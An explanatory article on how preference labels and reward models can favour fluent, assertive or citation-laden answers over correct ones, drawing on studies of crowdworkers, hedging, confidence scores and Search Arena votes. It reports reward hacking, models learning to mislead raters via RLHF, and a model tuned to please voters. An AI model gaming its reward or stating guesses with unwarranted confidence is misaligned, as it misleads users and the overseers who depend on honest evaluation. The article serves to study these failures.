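# Preference datasets that reward polished but incorrect answers

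## How preference labels become a training signal

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This makes it fluent but not good at answering questions, so developers train it further on records of what people like. The usual record is a preference pair: a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label for the answer that a rater preferred. The rater is a person or, in some datasets, another model. Training then shifts the model towards answers like the ones raters chose.

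Training on preference labels fails when raters pick the better-looking answer instead of the better one. An answer can be fluent, confident, long, neatly formatted and full of citations, and still be wrong. Here, "polish" means all such features of presentation, which can vary while correctness stays the same. If raters miss the errors in polished answers, or if a dataset rarely pairs a polished wrong answer with a plain correct one, training can reward polish instead of correctness.

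Developers accept this risk because many tasks have no reference answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Nobody can look that up the way they could look up who the president of the United States is. Someone who could not write a good answer can also often recognise the better of two. Polish is usually a fair clue to which one that is. A clear, well-ordered answer is easier to use, and a source that knows its subject tends to explain it better, so a rater who relies on presentation will probably choose the right answer in most pairs.

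### Making the dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two answers | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, two answers)

Someone chooses a prompt, a model usually generates the answers, and a person usually labels them. Each step can go wrong, and careful work at one does not make up for mistakes at another.

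If few of a dataset's prompts call for checkable facts, the labels will carry little information about factual accuracy, however good the raters are. It also matters who writes the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. If their labels are pooled with everyone else's, the training data may favour jargon itself, even in answers to patients who cannot follow it.

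The answers limit what a label can record even more strictly, because a feature that is the same in both answers can't affect which one the rater chooses. If both answers give the same false date, for example, the rater's choice can't penalize the error. Movva and colleagues therefore separate a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that vary between the two answers, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer wins. An omitted case is a kind of comparison that matters in use but is absent or rare in the dataset. Which cases are omitted depends largely on how the dataset's makers generate the answers. Pairing a strong model with a weak one, for instance, will tend to produce pairs in which the more accurate answer is also better written.

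A rater who labels answers can overlook an error or let the opening lines decide the choice, a habit Lambert lists as prefix bias. Even a careful label only shows which of two answers the rater preferred. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect, since both can be wrong. The recording format loses more information. In some early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers then reduced the marks to a binary choice for training, so "slightly nicer" and "the other one is false" became the same label.

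### From labels to a score

A label covers one pair and cannot be applied to a new answer, so developers use the labels to fit a scoring function. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note, began as a way of modelling matches between players. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

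P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give any answer such a score. In practice it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer together. For each pair, training tries to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

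The loss is about 0.11 when the chosen answer's reward is 2.2 points higher than the rejected answer's, and about 2.30 when it is 2.2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects training only to the extent that it influenced the raters' choices.

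Preference probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer to a given prompt doesn't change them. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is true, and a reward model ranks two false answers the same way it ranks two true ones.

Developers use the result in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy, which is the language model in training, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes, so that the quantity to maximise is

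average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

for prompts x and answers y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores an answer as β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and applies the same pairwise loss to that score. Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The system generates n answers, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. The methods differ considerably in how much compute they need and how strongly they optimise for the score, but any of them can pass a bias in the labels on to the answers users see.

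### Correctness, judgement and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that people casually call "quality". R* measures what the developer wants, such as whether a program is correct. R^human is an individual rater's verdict, usually made in limited time. R^train is the score that training raises, often the output of a reward model.

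R* is expensive to establish because it requires a gold label, a judgement of correctness made independently of the preference label, for example from a reference answer or by experts with no time limit. Hardly anyone can afford gold labels for a whole training set, so R^human stands in for R*. R^train then stands in for R^human, because a person cannot grade every answer during training. The learned score picks up the rater's blind spots, and the fitting adds further errors. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises R^train without improving what that score should measure. Wen and colleagues looked for it in an experiment with human evaluators.

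### A hundred pairs

A small invented dataset shows how the damage can happen with fairly good raters.

| Number of pairs | Polished answer | Plain answer | Raters choose polished | Raters choose plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | correct | wrong | 81 | 9 |
| 10 | wrong | correct | 7 | 3 |

Suppose the reward model can see only two features, each worth 0 or 1:

reward = a × correctness + b × polish

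In the 90 pairs, the polished answer leads by a + b. Raters chose it 90% of the time, so the best fit has σ(a + b) = 0.9, which gives a + b = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. In the 10 conflicting pairs, the polished answer leads by b − a, and raters chose it 70% of the time, so b − a = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 0.68 and b ≈ 1.52.

These raters picked the correct answer in 84 out of 100 pairs, yet polish adds more than twice as much to an answer's score as correctness does. A polished correct answer scores 2.20, a polished wrong one 1.52, a plain correct one 0.68 and a plain wrong one 0.

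Best-of-n selection chooses a polished correct answer when the batch contains one, so the problem goes unnoticed. On a hard question, the only correct answer in the batch may be plain, and selection then chooses a polished wrong answer over it every time, although raters made that mistake only 70% of the time. The size of the score gap still reflects the 70% rate, but selection uses only the order of the scores. RLHF pushes in the same direction less abruptly. A policy gains 1.52 points by adding polish and 0.68 by correcting an error, and polish is often easier to add.

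The usual test of a reward model can favour one that rewards polish over correctness. The test takes held-out comparisons, which are preference pairs that the developer kept out of training, and counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. On another hundred pairs with the same make-up, a scorer that always follows polish matches 81 + 7 = 88 of the raters' labels, while one that always follows correctness matches 81 + 3 = 84. Against gold labels, the correctness scorer matches all 100 and the polish scorer matches 90, missing all 10 pairs where polish and correctness conflict.

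The conclusion also depends on very few labels. If the raters had chosen the correct answer in 7 of the 10 conflicting pairs instead of 3, a change of four labels in a hundred, the weights would swap, with a ≈ 1.52 and b ≈ 0.68. Ten pairs are too few to say with any confidence which feature has the larger weight, because the standard error on b − a is about 0.69, not much smaller than the estimate.

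### When the conflicting pairs are missing

Without those 10 pairs, the other 90 determine only the sum a + b, which is 2.20. Weights of (2.20, 0), (0, 2.20) and (1.10, 1.10) predict the same probability for every remaining pair, so they have the same loss and accuracy, and no test on pairs of this kind can distinguish them. But for a polished wrong answer against a plain correct one, the first two predict opposite choices and the third predicts an even split. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that when two features are perfectly correlated in the data, their effects cannot be separated. Better raters would not help, because even a perfect rater would pick the polished answer in all 90 pairs.

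Collecting more preference pairs of the same kind would not stop a model from relying on spurious features, which predict the label without bearing on quality. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show that DPO can learn to rely on such features even with unlimited data. Their analysis uses a simplified setting in which the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models in robotics. Standard methods improved a little with extra comparisons and then plateaued, which the paper attributes to a growing reliance on spurious features.

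Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much a strong but imperfect correlation reduces a reward model's accuracy. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers with AI-generated ratings, to build training sets in which the ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees. To exclude human error, they computed the preference labels from a fixed formula (a quarter truthfulness, three quarters instruction-following). With a training correlation of 0.9, the reward model matched 67.6% of labels on new pairs of the same kind and 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was reversed. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%.

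Part of the drop comes from changing the test set, regardless of the training data, but the gap still doubles from about 5 points to about 10. Scores on the same-kind test changed by less than 2 points, so that test would have shown almost no sign of the problem. Neither feature in this experiment is polish, so the exact figures do not carry over to polish. The level of correlation is realistic, though. The two ratings correlate at 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback, and the gap was already 8 points in the training set built with a correlation of 0.6.

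The remedy has to be a different kind of comparison. The obvious choice is conflicting pairs with reliable labels. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study another kind, in which two equally good responses differ only in the spurious feature and a coin flip decides the winner. In the invented dataset, such a tie would pair a polished correct answer with a plain correct one, and it would affect only b. Adding 20 of these ties to the original 100 pairs moves the fit to a ≈ 1.01 and b ≈ 0.94, just enough to rank the plain correct answer above the polished wrong one. The improved reward model scores 84 on the original labels instead of 88.

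## Crowdworkers who overlook errors in assertive answers

The raters in the invented dataset chose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one in 7 of 10 pairs, but real raters may do better or worse. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks) find errors and whether an assertive tone makes them find fewer. Their raters scored each answer separately instead of choosing a winner, so the study concerns the judgements behind preference labels.

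### What lowers an overall score

The researchers listed ten kinds of error that would count against almost any answer: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's scope (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting instructions, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting material in the request (which they call inconsistency), and self-contradiction. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained each kind of error. A separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models and the datasets' own reference texts. The researchers collected 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

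They then used Lasso regression, a form of linear regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, to estimate how much each kind of error lowers the overall score. Six of the ten kinds kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual error and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four kinds each occurred in under 1% of answers, so the result doesn't show that people ignore harmful content or bad grammar.

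Factual error may have had a small weight because the people giving overall scores did not notice the errors, or because they noticed but did not mind much. The marks for factual error were also noisier than those for refusal, with agreement between raters of 0.64 and 0.94 respectively, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Noise in a predictor tends to pull its weight towards zero, so some of the gap between the weights for refusal and factual error may be an artefact.

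Carelessness doesn't explain much of why these raters missed errors. The researchers included some answers to a different prompt, and raters scored them below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. Crowdworkers on other projects have been less careful. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% passed an attention check designed to be easy, despite screening, pilots and a bonus for passing.

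The mismatched answers also revealed a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, so an answer to the wrong question should have seemed as factual as any other. Raters still marked more factual errors in such answers. They seem to have formed an overall opinion first and let it influence the separate judgements.

### Changing the tone

For the second experiment, the researchers gave models a hidden instruction before each prompt. One version asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, and another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one, as if the model knew the topic very well. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no instruction. This produced 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves, because a cautious tone might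 change how many errors an answer actually contains. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group marked as having an error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction | Factual error, crowdworkers | Factual error, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
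| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowdworkers marked far too few errors in every setting, especially in assertive answers. The rate at which researchers marked factual errors nearly doubled from the cautious to the assertive setting, while the crowdworkers' rate fell by more than two thirds. Crowdworkers marked 57% as many factual errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, and 9% as many in assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers' factual judgements.

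Raters may miss errors partly because they have too little time. Hosking and colleagues told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid £0.60 for checking a pair of answers. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error each. Raters with so little time have to choose which claims to look up, and a confidently worded claim probably seems less in need of checking.

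If the researchers split their 300 answers evenly, each setting had about 60, so a rate of 24.6% comes to about 14 wrong answers and a rate of 12.5% to six or seven. These counts are too small to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors. The fall in the rate of errors the crowdworkers reported, from 7.1% to 2.2%, rests on several times as many answers and is less likely to be due to chance. The researchers concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. They also combined the crowdworkers' verdicts by taking the most common one, so an error that only one person noticed would not appear in the crowd's figures.

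A bigger limitation is that the instructions changed more than the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, a model instructed to be cautious said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. The same model gave a recipe when instructed to be assertive. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The experiment therefore measures what happens with assertive answers as models write them, but it can't isolate the effect of wording on a fixed claim.

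The overall scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues warn that they cannot tell the direction of causation, since assertive answers may really be better, or raters may perceive good answers as assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, produced more assertive answers than other models at the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways as well.

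The experimental settings are slightly more informative than the correlation. The assertive instruction raised overall scores only slightly, while the cautious one produced the lowest-rated answers. Raters seem to have disliked uncertainty more than they liked confidence.

### Disliking hedges and liking boasts

The usual account treats rewarding confidence and penalising restraint as a single effect. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on why models bluff, holds that preference data does both. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for each effect in four preference datasets used to train a public reward model. They counted expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's...") and hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") in the chosen and rejected texts.

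The researchers had expected raters to favour expressions of certainty but found the reverse. Such expressions appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with added certainty. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 8% less often than text with added certainty and 9% less often than plain text. These preferences are slight, and pooling four datasets can hide differences between them.

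If raters only penalise hedges, training removes phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and the policy states answers plainly whether or not it has good grounds for them. Training would also turn "It's Nouakchott" into "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" if raters rewarded claims of certainty.

The reward model trained on these datasets fits the second description. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A policy trained on those scores would gain 5.89 points by dropping a hedge and lose 3.21 by adding an expression of certainty to a plain statement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 means a 99.7% chance of preferring the plain reply, a far stronger preference than the raters' own 9% leaning. Some of that difference could come from testing the model on replies much shorter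 than the texts it was trained on.

Plain statements mislead people about as much as expressions of certainty do. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the opening words of an AI's replies and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time, whether it expressed certainty or made a plain statement. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Removing the hedge from a guess is therefore enough to make people treat it as knowledge, and a developer who screened answers for expressions of certainty would miss the problem.

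In the same paper, models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges when asked to state how sure they were, while earlier versions of the same models did the opposite. This can happen even if raters don't like expressions of certainty. The reward model gives its highest scores to plain replies, which contain neither, but a prompt that asks for a statement of confidence rules those out, and the reward model scores certainty above hedging.

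Raters have some reason to distrust hedged answers, which are wrong more often on average. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%. Zhou and colleagues did not hold correctness fixed, so some of the penalty they found for hedging may be sensible suspicion. But distrusting hedges is a poor way to catch errors, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* carried no hedge. People also mark down hedged answers that are right. In a collaborative task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a misplaced hedge lowered participants' average correctness rating for correct turns from 81.9 to 59.3 out of 100.

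### Random confidence figures

Researchers can separate confidence from content by attaching a confidence score to an answer without changing the answer itself. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* with RewardBench, a public set of comparisons for testing reward models. They added an instruction explaining a confidence scale from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. The main tests used one ordinary reward model and one DPO model.

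When the two candidates differed only in the figure, both models consistently gave the higher score to the one with the high figure, whether RewardBench lists the answer as the better or the worse of its pair. In another condition, the researchers gave the better answer a low figure and the worse answer a high one. Both models had separated the original pairs well, but they now picked many more of the worse answers. The figures were random, so they gave no reason to prefer either answer.

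Leng and colleagues also argue that RLHF makes models overconfident and worsens their calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Their results support this only in part. They tested Llama 3 8B on six datasets with two styles of prompt, and ordinary RLHF lowered its calibration error in 9 of the 12 comparisons with the starting model. This may be partly because the trained model usually got more answers right, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model. When Mistral 7B answered directly, its error rose in five of six cases, but only slightly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites an earlier result in which numerical confidence also became better calibrated after RLHF.

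The prompts in ordinary training of this kind never requested a confidence figure, so the reward model had none to score. When Leng and colleagues added the request to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the same reward model, Llama's calibration error rose above the starting model's in 9 of 12 comparisons. When Llama answered directly, its stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is better evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the policy, and it suggests that the damage depends on whether training elicits confidence figures for the reward model to score.

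One of their remedies retrains the reward model to score preferred answers higher when they come with high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they come with low confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, this lowered Llama's error under direct answering from 0.173 after ordinary RLHF to 0.121. The method is cheap because it requires no gold labels, but without them, if raters preferred a polished wrong answer, it would teach the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer.

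### The hedge penalty in newer reward models

All of these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since built preference datasets with such biases in mind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repeated the hedging test on the old reward model that Zhou and colleagues had scored and on four more recent ones, one of which led the RewardBench 2 ranking.

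The test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer and left the rest unchanged. A reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The penalty on hedges evidently persisted, and weaker content cannot explain it because the content of each answer stayed the same.

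Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining. They separately averaged the reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference as a "hedging" direction, and subtracted that direction before the model computed a score. Afterwards, the reward models favoured the direct version of an answer on questions they could rank correctly and the hedged version on questions they got wrong, so they already contained some information about their own reliability that the bias had obscured.

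Correcting a bias towards long answers may bring back the bias towards assertive ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising length, a common correction, also removes hedges and so shifts training towards rewarding stated confidence. The paper's experiments did not test that step directly.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

The mistakes described so far lean in one direction, but raters are also inconsistent. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared scores that the same person gave to identical or nearly identical material. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, 29% of ratings on three pairs of equivalent prompts differed by more than 15 points.

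When the researchers filtered out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This figure covers only harm ratings, so it doesn't show that 18.6% of preference labels are unreliable, and it isn't evidence about factual correctness. It also doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better, because there is no gold label for harm here and dropping raters at random would also flip some close votes. A more informative result is that raters with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, so their inconsistency did not simply average out.

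When raters share a tendency to overlook errors in assertive answers, the reward model learns to put less weight on correctness and more on polish. If the raters in the invented dataset had instead flipped some labels at random, both weights would have shrunk.

Working conditions could be another source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained distress may come to favour emotionally validating replies. Their paper offers a hypothesis, an audit framework and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from raters. In an illustrative calculation, if a fifth of labels came from affected raters whose preference for validating replies was 15 percentage points stronger, the overall preference would shift by 3 points, however many labels a company collected. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly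 from content moderation. The most direct test of the hypothesis would be whether the preference grows with a rater's exposure to distressing material, but this would need records that only the companies hold.

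## Public votes that reward citations whether or not they support the claim

The crowdworkers in these studies judged answers to other people's questions, so they had to guess what the asker wanted. Voters on a public site compare answers to their own questions and know what they wanted. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, so these voters may be no better at noticing a false one. Citations should help, because voters can open the links and check. Search Arena, a voting site for language models that search the web before answering, recorded enough votes to examine whether citations help an answer win only when they support its claims.

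### Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes seven weeks of voting between March and May 2025. Visitors voted in a tab of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models that later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor typed a question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and could then vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad. The researchers released 12,652 votes and 24,069 conversations between 13 models and users from 136 countries.

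Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a specific fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or creative writing, which often have no single correct answer, so the researchers do not treat the winning answer as the correct one. To check that users weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 samples. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. With so few samples, the margin of error is at least nine points. Like the users, the experts chose the answers they preferred, so their agreement doesn't show that the winning answers were correct.

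To find which features of an answer are associated with winning, Miroyan and colleagues gave each language model a Bradley–Terry score and added terms for differences between the two answers, such as length. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of that feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual for normalised features, then between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 58% of the time, and an answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the time.

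These preferences are mild, and some are reasonable. The length coefficient fell to 0.156 on factual lookups, where a short answer is often enough. Citing Wikipedia had a negative coefficient, −0.071, while citing technical sites, community blogs and social media had small positive ones. The researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more current information.

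### Supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations

The number of citations doesn't measure whether they support the claims, so the researchers examined 780 conversations, about 100 from each of eight types of question. They collected over 20,000 of the cited web pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, split each answer into claims paired with their links, compared each claim with the text of the linked page, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers counted the pairs with each label and added the counts to the Bradley–Terry model.

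Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. For contradicting citations, the paper reports that the effect was not significant but shows the estimate only in a plot, without a number. The uncertainty of all three estimates also appears only in that plot, as intervals computed by bootstrapping (refitting the model many times on random resamples of the data). Voters may still penalize contradicting citations. If these were rare, for example, the estimate would be too imprecise to show a moderate penalty.

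The other two coefficients are nearly equal, but this could partly come from labelling errors. If the copied text of a web page is incomplete, a supporting citation can be labelled irrelevant, which could inflate the coefficient for irrelevant citations. Experts validated some of the labels, but the paper gives no error rate. Length may also contribute, because longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and the description of this regression mentions no control for length. A claim with an irrelevant citation can also still be true.

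Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more irrelevant citations tended to win. Their conference poster concludes that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources", but this is stronger than their evidence, which they call correlational. A direct test would show voters the same answer, with supporting links for some and unrelated links for others.

The site randomly varied one feature of citations, their format. In an early analysis, Arena found a small but statistically significant coefficient of 0.044 for a standardised format compared with each company's own style. In the later paper, Miroyan and colleagues found no significant effect. Format therefore seems to matter much less than the number of citations.

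*Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference*, a post by King, Miroyan and Wu for the site's users, presents the effect of citations more favourably. They write that references make answers feel grounded and credible even if users don't click on them, and that "trust is earned through transparency". But an unopened link makes an answer transparent only if the linked page supports the claim, and the post leaves out the result for irrelevant links.

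Votes like these can serve as preference pairs, and the poster cites the language model Olmo 3 as an example of their use in training. If the coefficients are roughly right, a reward model fitted to these votes alone would probably not score a supporting link much above an irrelevant one. A policy could then raise its score by adding links without finding better sources.

### How far votes follow the facts

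Votes do carry some information about content. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary text section of Chatbot Arena, and turned off inline citations so they would not sway voters. Of 544 votes, 143 went to the version with search, 156 to the version without, and 245 were ties. On factual lookups, however, users preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). Better facts are a likely reason, since its answers had no links. The evidence is modest because the researchers compared eight types of question, and at least one of eight would show a result this strong by chance about 9% of the time.

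*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) automatically scored the answers in about 7,000 Search Arena comparisons on how many of the important facts, or "nuggets", they contained. The scores correlated significantly with users' votes. But longer answers usually contain more facts, so this correlation may partly reflect users' preference for longer answers.

Differences in basic accuracy explain little of the ranking on Search Arena. Miroyan and colleagues tested ten of the models on 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. All ten scored between 89% and 94%, but their win rates ranged from 29% to 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search answered 90.6% correctly, slightly less than GPT-4o mini with search at 91.2%, yet its win rate was 66.7% compared with 29.3% for GPT-4o mini. The models may differ more in accuracy on harder questions, but voters clearly preferred some models for something SimpleQA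 does not measure.

### Adjusting the ranking for style

The operators of Chatbot Arena had already tried to separate style from substance in its rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from the group that ran the site, introduced "style control", which uses the same extended model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z lists the differences in style between their answers, and γ gives the weight of each difference. LMSYS used four features: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, then normalised the result. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for more between short answers than between long ones. Before normalisation, the difference is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens and 0.02 for answers of 500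 and 520 tokens.

With all four features included, length had a coefficient of 0.249 and none of the others exceeded 0.031. Without length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. LMSYS then ranked the models by β alone, which estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same style. Some ranks changed a lot, as these examples show. Models can share a rank when the votes do not clearly separate them.

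| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The adjustment can remove the average advantage of the four features, which makes it harder for a company to climb the ranking by padding answers or adding bullet points. Other kinds of polish, such as a confident tone, still affect β unless the operators measure them too. LMArena later added a similar control for emotional tone.

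Style control doesn't measure correctness, no matter how many features the operators add. Suppose two models write answers of the same length and format, but one makes far more factual errors and voters don't notice them. The votes split evenly, and with no style differences to adjust for, the adjusted ranking still places the two models equally.

The adjustment can also take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. A single coefficient for length also applies the same correction to every question, although in Search Arena length mattered less than half as much for factual lookups as it did overall. When Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length, citations and types of source at once, the scores of the top models moved closer together. This could mean that the models had differed mainly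 in polish, or that the better models wrote longer answers and cited more sources.

Style control also leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains a reward model on them without a similar correction still trains on the voters' preference for longer answers.

### The dispute over public votes

Surge AI argues that no such correction can make the votes reliable. The company sells human annotation, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting a free alternative. It says voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold headers and emojis, and its own staff, by its account, disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes they analysed.

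Two of its examples are hard to defend. In one, a user asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer placed the line at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who followed that answer could make nearly twice as much batter as the pan should hold, or about half as much.

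These examples show that false answers sometimes win, but not how often. Surge AI says 52% of the votes in its sample were wrong, but doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them or how it treated ties. Ties matter because voters have four options, and two careful people can easily disagree about whether one answer is slightly better or both are equally good. Disagreeing with a vote also doesn't make it wrong when the question is which of two poems is nicer. The 68% agreement in Search Arena suggests that votes there were better than random, though it comes from different questions and a small sample. Surge AI offers no evidence for its claim about two seconds.

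The operators defend votes as evidence of what real users want. LMArena calls human preferences essential to building better AI and describes them as "subjective, diverse, and complex". King and colleagues argue that many real questions have no single right answer, so only people can judge which response helps. When critics objected that companies could privately test many versions of a model before release, the operators replied that the rankings "reflect millions of fresh, real human preferences", as The Decoder reported. Arena also argued that any non-trivial gain in score must come from a substantial improvement in the model.

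That last argument holds only if pleasing voters counts as improvement. In April 2025, Meta submitted to LMArena a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Surge AI describes the model as answering "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of the time. Votes for such a model may be sincere, but they are poor evidence that its answers are correct.

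Arena's operators conceded much of this point in 2026, when they added an optional ranking that includes factual accuracy. They explained that votes may not always reflect accuracy because checking claims by hand is slow. Arena's software extracts the claims that can be verified on the web, and a system of search agents estimates how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average estimate wins a "factuality battle", and the ranking combines these results with the votes, giving accuracy a default weight of 25%. An answer that makes no checkable claims cannot lose a factuality battle, so the ranking relies on voters to penalise answers that are unhelpful because they avoid such claims.

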